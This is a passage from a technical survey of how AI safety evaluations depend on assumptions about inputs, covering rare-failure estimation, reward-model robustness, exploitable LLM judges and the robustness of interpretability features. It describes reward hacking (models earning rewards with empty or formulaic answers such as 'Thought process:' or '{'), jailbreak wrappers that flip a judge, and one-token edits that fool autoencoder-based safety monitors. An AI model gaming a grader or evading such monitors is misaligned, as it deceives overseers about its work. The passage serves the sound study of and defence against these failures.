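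The forecasts get worse when the deployment differs from the test. In one experiment, users tried to get a model to reveal a password. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment contained the other types, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that if the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. So similarity scores between test prompts and traffic can't justify the assumption Jones and colleagues make.

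Their own remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained this way may lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, where the score doesn't count it. They found no such leaks in about 8,000 longer answers from a trained model.

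Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the risk of each request and extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk. Their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%. The split was random, so this result also depends on both groups having the same distribution.

### Low probability estimation

The methods that work on one request treat the request as fixed and the model's answer as random. Wu and Hilton instead make the model always choose its most likely token, so all the randomness is in the input, and ask how often an input from a distribution $D$ will produce a certain rare output. They call this problem low probability estimation. A solution would let developers estimate the rate of failures so rare that no realistic sample would contain one.

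Wu and Hilton tested four methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers. They used the eight synthetic distributions mentioned at the start, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

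The methods belong to two families. The first, importance sampling over inputs, has two versions. One makes each token more likely if it tends to raise the score of the rare output. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and proposes changes with a technique borrowed from GCG, so it resembles a jailbreak search that also tracks how unlikely its inputs are.

The second family, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without looking for an input that fails. Its main method records the final activations for each input and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output.

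Both families did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it can find an input that causes the failure. They compare the problem to a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. We can still easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function's output as random. A dangerous model might similarly have a trigger that no search could find. Wu and Hilton also hope that training a model to lower such an estimate could remove failures that adversarial training would miss, since adversarial training needs examples of the failure.

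#### A newer estimator and a way to score it

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) reuses the same models and distributions and adds a method that divides a rare event into less rare steps. The method starts with a large set of artificial activations, keeps the ones closest to producing the rare output, copies and slightly changes them, and repeats this until some produce it. If it keeps one in ten at each of nine steps, the estimate is $(1/10)^9$, or one in a billion. The activations are drawn from a fitted statistical distribution, so some may not correspond to any real text.

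Parulekar and Liu also changed the rule for scoring estimators. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite if the estimate is exactly zero, and importance sampling over inputs often gave estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The new rule gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its best estimate. A setting controls how much more the rule penalizes underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

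The best method depends on that setting. When underestimates and overestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, the older method did better, because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer the older method for that reason.

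The rarest results are also uncertain because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so even the "true" probabilities could easily be off by half. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guaranteed bounds.

### Nobody can write down the distribution of human text

Low probability estimation starts with an exactly specified input distribution. Importance sampling over inputs weights each input it tries by $p/q$, where $p$ is the input's exact probability under that distribution. This probability is easy to calculate for random hexadecimal strings, whose tokens are independent, but no one can calculate the probability that a chatbot's next user will type a certain paragraph.

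Importance sampling over answers doesn't have this problem, because a language model assigns an exact probability to each token it might write. This is a major reason Angell and colleagues could apply it to real safety failures in models with billions of parameters. Researchers have so far used the input methods only to predict single tokens in models with at most four layers. Activation extrapolation needs only samples from the distribution, so in principle a developer could run it on logged traffic. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried this, and few developers could check the results against billions of real requests.

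Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution. Every input would then have a known probability, but the estimate would apply to model-written requests, which can differ from what people type in ways that are hard to measure.

Their other suggestion is a distribution "wide enough" to give at least some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. They propose it for detecting a model that behaves well in training and badly afterward. If every input is at most $K$ times as likely in deployment as under $D$, then

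$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{failure}) \le K \times P_D(\text{failure})$$

With a $K$ of one million, a failure rate of one in a billion under $D$ would guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% in deployment, even if the traffic changed completely within that limit. This would solve the problem of the untested 1%, but $K$ can be enormous. Suppose $D$ gave equal probability to each of the more than $10^{140}$ thirty-token prompts that Wu and Hilton's vocabulary allows. If one prompt made up a millionth of deployment requests, $K$ would have to be at least $10^{134}$, and the developer would need to estimate failure rates of around $10^{-137}$ to get the same guarantee. A useful $D$ would have to be much closer to real traffic without leaving out any possible prompts.

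Steering or fine-tuning an unsafe version requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators of a closed model are mostly limited to counting failures and sampling repeatedly. They can also forecast from the highest scores if they can collect enough answers per request. The table lists what each method assumes about the inputs.

| Method | Assumption about inputs |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | The tests are independent random draws from the deployment traffic |
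| Repeated sampling of answers | Users send exactly the tested request |
| Importance sampling over answers | Users send exactly the tested request |
| Forecasting from the highest scores | The test and deployment distributions are equal, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of request |
| Reweighting old tests | Every kind of input in the traffic also appears in the tests, and its share of each is known |
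| Importance sampling over inputs | The exact probability of every input is known |
| Activation extrapolation, including the July 2026 method | The sampled inputs come from the deployment distribution, and a simple statistical model of their activations also holds for rare inputs |

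## Testing reward models and AI judges

Most estimates of a failure rate treat the inputs, such as user requests, as fixed. A reward model's inputs change during training, because the answers it scores come from a model that is learning from those scores. That model moves toward whatever scores high, so the reward model may soon have to score answers unlike any in its benchmark.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

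A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give the standard objective for such pairs, which training maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

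Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives a 73% probability that a rater would pick the better one. A difference of 3 would give 95%. Only the difference affects the probability, so a score can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

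Any feature that tends to accompany better answers can raise the score, whether or not it makes an answer better. Length is a common example. Wu and colleagues add that training sets are usually small because human judgments are expensive, and that a reward model picks up such accidental patterns more easily from a small set.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely, collects new answers from it, and repeats this many times. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates. If one answer in 1,000 contains an error that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the error, best-of-1,000 sampling will return an answer with that error 63%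 of the time.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to answers from the current version of the model in training, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers can be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces such a benchmark, reports that accuracy on it predicts best-of-$n$ results well but is not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning. It advises developers to reuse a top reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of just taking the finished model.

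The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on reward models that reason in writing before they score an answer. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used the reward models to train other models.

### Over-optimization

Researchers had often seen quality fall when they trained a model too hard against a reward model, but measuring the effect with human raters was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgments to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell,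 an effect they call overoptimization.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

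where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Sampling more answers than that would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

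Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy's scores can't be the only cause of the decline in gold scores, because a higher proxy score would then still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gain would be smaller than the gain in proxy score.

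The gold scores came from another reward model, so this experiment couldn't detect errors both models shared. Over-optimization against real human preferences could be worse than these curves show.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve. The gain in true quality is at most

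$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ is the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimizing against the proxy. More data helps very slowly. Even with $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 38%.

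In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. The exact shape is less certain because, for the smallest proxy, fits to $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and the researchers list human preferences and actual training as future work.

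Over-optimization doesn't always follow the curve from 2022. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so optimizing against the proxy does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the answers that optimization makes more common.

At the other extreme, true quality may never improve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen what looked like a successful training run. The researchers built the proxy to reward style, so it was worse than most developers would use.

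### Rewriting answers without changing their merit

A developer can look for such errors before training by altering answer pairs whose correct ranking is already known. Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to pairs from the RewardBench benchmark and checked whether ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer. This applies the paired test described earlier to rankings. Because most of the changes affect both answers equally, the ranking should stay the same even if a change makes the text uglier.

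The table shows results for one of the better models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in math problems | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of faulty code | 93% | 22% |
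| The other answer's code appended where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

The math result reveals a flaw in the original benchmark. Every correct solution gave its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one gave it under a heading, so a reward model could improve its accuracy by recognizing the format.

The misleading comments pushed eight of the ten models below 50%. When both programs had "# bad" after every line, accuracy fell by no more than 7 points for nine of the ten, so the presence of comments alone doesn't explain the drop below 50%. The models apparently used the content of the comments as evidence of the code's quality. A model trained against such a reward model could learn to write "# good" after every line instead of fixing the code.

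Some failures depended heavily on the model. When harmful requests were wrapped in one well-known jailbreak prompt, a 70-billion-parameter judge went from preferring the refusal in 91% of pairs to 8%, while several other models were hardly affected. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one on answers with human quality ratings $s$ and added an automatic paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each answer. Training minimized

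$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

so the reward model lost points for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
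| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The training covered only paraphrases, but it also reduced the average loss of accuracy from the other changes in all four categories. Wu and colleagues report that it cut the loss on hard chat by roughly half. This overstates the improvement, because about half of it came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs. Its loss shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs, so reporting only the size of the loss would make the new model look better on safety when it was worse.

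The new reward model was still more useful in practice. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, an AI judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, so human raters would have been a stronger check.

Making a reward model more robust may not have to reduce its ordinary accuracy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make an answer better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to detect the change. They also paired answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them as a tie, since neither answered it. Average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%, with the largest gain in safety, and the reward model was also more robust on reWordBench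 than the alternatives they tried.

### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short answers, a developer can test every possible answer instead of a list of chosen changes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma, but each answer is only one token long. The researchers then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

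Two reward models from the same developer produced very different lists. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other gave its highest score to "freedom" and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first list reflects training for harmlessness and the second reflects training for helpfulness. All ten models ranked high on the same leaderboard, so a developer might have assumed they were interchangeable.

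Several models also gave very low scores to names of minority groups, a bias that an accuracy score would be unlikely to show. In the second model's list, "homosexuals" ranked second to last, below "jihadists". This is probably because such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety training data. A model trained to maximize these scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups at all, although the study didn't test this.

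More common words tended to score higher, even though a word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer. This is partly because positive words are common in English. After the researchers accounted for that, the effect was still statistically significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. They suspect that reward models inherit the effect from the language models they are built on.

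The reward models' scores also distinguished more sharply among positive words when the question asked for the best thing, and among negative words when it asked for the worst. Raters normally choose the better of two answers, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this could leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Those differences matter to a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers.

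This survey is a screening test, because a high score for a strange token matters in training only if the model sometimes produces that token, and chat models rarely answer in one word. Christian and colleagues used GCG to search longer answers and found similar biases, but there are too many possible sentences to score them all.

### Submitting answers with no content

Many developers now use an AI judge in place of a reward model for questions with a known answer. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and the response from the model being trained. That model receives a reward of 1 if the judge marks the response correct and 0 if it doesn't.

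Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious flaw in LLM judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase like "Thought process:", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had consistently marked them correct.

They then tested a range of judges with ten empty or formulaic responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the rest were openings such as "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of the responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows some of the results next to each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary benchmark for judges.

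| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.50% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.30% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges are within about three points of each other in accuracy, but their average false-positive rates range from 6% to 81%. The paper's summary gives rates as high as 80%, but the rate for a single answer can be higher. Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space as the solution to 95.1% of problems from AIME, a difficult math competition.

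Some common remedies were unreliable. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before its verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts, its average false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, though the same approach lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger judges weren't safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance to false positives.

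Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from an average of 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. Judges also often need to see open-ended questions to grade the answers. These results also show that a judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt and settings.

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing this by training the judge on examples of the problem. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgments and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples.

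| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came with the ordinary judgments, although the first version also used a different prompt. The extra examples then cut the highest remaining rate by about three quarters, and the judge still agreed with people about as well as before. The result is encouraging, but it covers only ten known answers. The researchers also searched for phrases similar in meaning to "Thought process:" and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" for 16.1% of grade-school problems.

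Newer judges have improved unevenly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, submitted 14 formulaic answers to two Qwen models from 2026. One accepted each answer on at most 1.5% of 471 math problems. The other rejected nearly everything except a lone opening brace, "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 answers would be only about 6%, so a developer needs to see the rate for each answer.

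### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge may have several such flaws, and a false-positive rate doesn't show which of them will matter. If the model in training never writes a lone brace, the judge's weakness for braces is harmless. Lyu and colleagues therefore combined two measurements. A pattern's propensity is how often the model produces it before training, and its exposure is the average number of rewards it earns in each training step:

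$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step. Suppose there are 256 answers in a step. A pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$ rewards. A pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first pattern should take hold sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

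The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns, including lone symbols, claims of authority and instructions to the grader. On its own, the model produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that a pattern common in one was rare in another.

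Before each run, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

The 36 main runs used seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 of the runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of the 12, it ranked highest on neither of these two factors.

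These 12 runs started from only three versions of the model, so they aren't fully independent confirmations. Six further runs are a stronger test. Each started from its own version, with just two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different ones. Exposure again identified the first pattern exploited in every run.

Exposure is less of an improvement over the false-positive rate for predicting whether a pattern will be exploited at all. In the 24 core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons. The false-positive rate alone gave the right order in 93.7%. A developer who can test only the judge would therefore learn a good deal about which flaws are dangerous, but less about which one will be exploited first during training.

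The study also shows that a more accurate judge can be the worse choice. A fine-tuned judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. But on hard problems, the fine-tuned judge was exploited in all three runs, and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

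#### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on those it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with high exposure. The probable reason is the training method, GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer pushes the model with a strength of

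$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The strength is 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight, and 0.54 if it accepts six. An empty answer that the judge accepts gains relatively little on an easy problem, where most of the rewards go to correct answers, but it may be the only answer that earns anything on a hard one. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tested a judge only on easy problems might well conclude that it was safe to train against.

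#### What exposure didn't predict

Exposure describes the model before training, and it predicted only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern took over 10 to 130 steps after the first. The judge accepted this later pattern more often than the first. Once the first exploit appears in most answers, answers that use it no longer score better than average. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then displace it, if the model still occasionally produces that pattern.

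Blocking a known flaw also gave little protection. In four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern. All four still ended in exploitation by another pattern, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which pattern it would be. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited, the next exploit came only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

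The planted patterns are the biggest limitation. In the main runs they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally have. In three runs without planted patterns, against the most vulnerable judge, the model showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The trained model was also small, and a larger one might discover patterns that were not on the list. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows that a model can find such flaws without planted patterns, but it doesn't show whether exposure would have predicted the outcome.

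No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. That number probably depends on run length and learning rate, so other developers shouldn't use it as a safety threshold. Longer training would give a rare pattern more time to accumulate rewards.

### What a test report should contain

A report on a reward model needs the same basic information as any other safety claim, such as the version, the date and the source of the test inputs. It also needs to describe the training the reward model is meant for. The entries in this example are invented.

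| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 80,000 comparisons by human raters, with answers from four chat models |
| Accuracy on benchmark answers | 92% of 2,000 pairs |
| Accuracy on the trained model's own answers | 84% of 1,000 pairs before training, 71% at the final checkpoint |
| Accuracy on rewritten answers | 81% after paraphrasing, 38% with misleading comments in code |
| Extreme scores | Three names of ethnic groups among the 50 lowest one-word answers |
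| Highest false-positive rate | "I have verified this answer", accepted on 70% of 500 hard prompts |
| Highest exposure | Invented citations: produced 1.5% of the time, accepted 55% of the time, 2.1 rewards per step of 256 answers |
| Planned optimization | 300 steps, with a stop if human ratings fall at two checks in a row |

The third row is more relevant to training than the benchmark accuracy above it, and it requires new human judgments of the model's own answers throughout training. People should do at least part of this grading because AI judges may share the reward model's errors, and they tend to prefer model-written text. If human ratings level off or fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, the developer is probably over-optimizing.

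Measuring a false-positive rate requires defining when a bad answer counts as accepted. This is clear for a judge that answers yes or no, but a reward model only gives a score. A reasonable rule is to count a bad answer as accepted if it scores above the average of the model's other answers to the same prompt, because GRPO makes such answers more common. The report should list every pattern the developer tried, including those the reward model rejected, so that readers can see what the test left out.

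Measuring propensity takes many samples. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers for each version of the model at each difficulty level. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers could still occur up to 0.075% of the time. At 256 answers per step, its exposure would be at most 0.19 occurrences per step, but if a developer generated 100 times as many answers, it could be as high as 19.

The developer should measure propensity and false-positive rates again during training, because the model's behavior changes and a second flaw can replace the first. The developer should also repeat these measurements after changing the judge's prompt or adding a rule that blocks a known exploit, before training continues.

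## Testing interpretability findings and activation probes

Some safety claims rest on what happens inside a model rather than on its answers. A developer might report that a feature labeled "deception" stayed inactive throughout a test. This is reassuring only if deception would have activated the feature in the kind of text the test contained. Researchers mostly use ordinary written text to learn what a feature responds to, so these claims also depend on an assumption about inputs.

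### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages in a text collection that activate it most strongly, so the label can reflect only what the collection contains.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can depend on the text used to study it. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have chosen a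 clear label that failed on the other two.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a shared pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets that strongly activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

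Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content, so the top ten in almost any direction will resemble each other. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the possible activations, so each collection's top ten come from a different region. Some meanings did carry over between collections. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, though most of those trends ran in the same direction. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

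### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations $h$ at one point in the model into a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from those features as $\hat{h}$. According to Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Averaged over a text collection $T$, that is

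$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim T}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|\right]$$

The penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active at once and a person has some chance of describing each one. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features.

As in refusal training, text outside $T$ adds nothing to this average, so the reconstruction may be inaccurate there. Rare text inside $T$ has little effect on the average either. Suppose software logs make up 0.1% of the collection, and the autoencoder loses 10% of the information in ordinary text and 90% in logs. The average loss is 10.08%, almost the same as for ordinary text alone. The objective also contains no labels, so an accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that the labels are right.

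The best direct evidence that labels get worse on unfamiliar inputs comes from image classifiers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from ordinary photographs. GPT-5.5 labeled each feature from the 25 photographs that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of the most active features fit new images. The labels fit ordinary photographs more often than corrupted images or images of unfamiliar things, especially in the later layers of the network. Karmacharya and colleagues exploited this by using unusual combinations of features to detect unfamiliar images, but they have not tested the method on language.

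### Changing features with one token

For language models, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far a small edit to a text can change its features. By robustness they mean that similar texts should have similar features and unrelated texts should have different ones. For a text $x$ with features $z(x)$, they search for

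$$\max_{x'}\ d_z\big(z(x), z(x')\big) \quad \text{with} \quad d_x(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

where $d_x$ counts the tokens that differ and $d_z$ is the share of the most active features that the two texts don't have in common. The larger this maximum, the less robust the features. A second version of the search tries to make the features of $x'$ resemble those of an unrelated target text. Each version can aim at the whole set of active features or at a single feature, which gives four scenarios:

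| | All active features | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| **No target text** | Make the set as different as possible from the original's | Switch on one of the least active features, or switch off one of the most active |
| **Unrelated target text** | Make the set resemble the target's | Switch on a feature that is active only for the target, or switch off one that is active only for the original |

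The researchers adapted GCG, the token-swapping search described earlier, to replace or add only one token. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. In the main experiment, the original texts were harmful requests and the targets were harmless prompts. Changing or adding a single token nearly doubled the share of features a request had in common with its unrelated target. When the search had no target, it left only about 20% to 30% of the original's most active features in place. Searches aimed at a single feature usually succeeded for more than 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features that were initially least active, many of which probably never activate on any text.

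The model's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained probes on these activations to detect a general property of each text, such as whether it was a harmful request. After the one-token edits, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's summaries of the edited texts also rarely mentioned the new token. A safety monitor that relied on the autoencoder's features could therefore miss a harmful request that the model still represented as harmful.

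This comparison favors the probes because the search was designed to change the autoencoder's features, not the probes' output. A search aimed at the probes might have done much better. The researchers also didn't test whether the model still refused the edited requests, so we know more about its activations than about its behavior.

The definition also has a weakness, because it assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly. Most of the texts had no more than 30 tokens, and adding "not" can reverse a text's meaning, in which case the features ought to change. Li and colleagues' synonym test avoids most of this problem. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder, and none of the individual features the researchers were tracking switched on or off. Ordinary rewording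 therefore seems to change the overall set of features a good deal while leaving strongly active ones in place.

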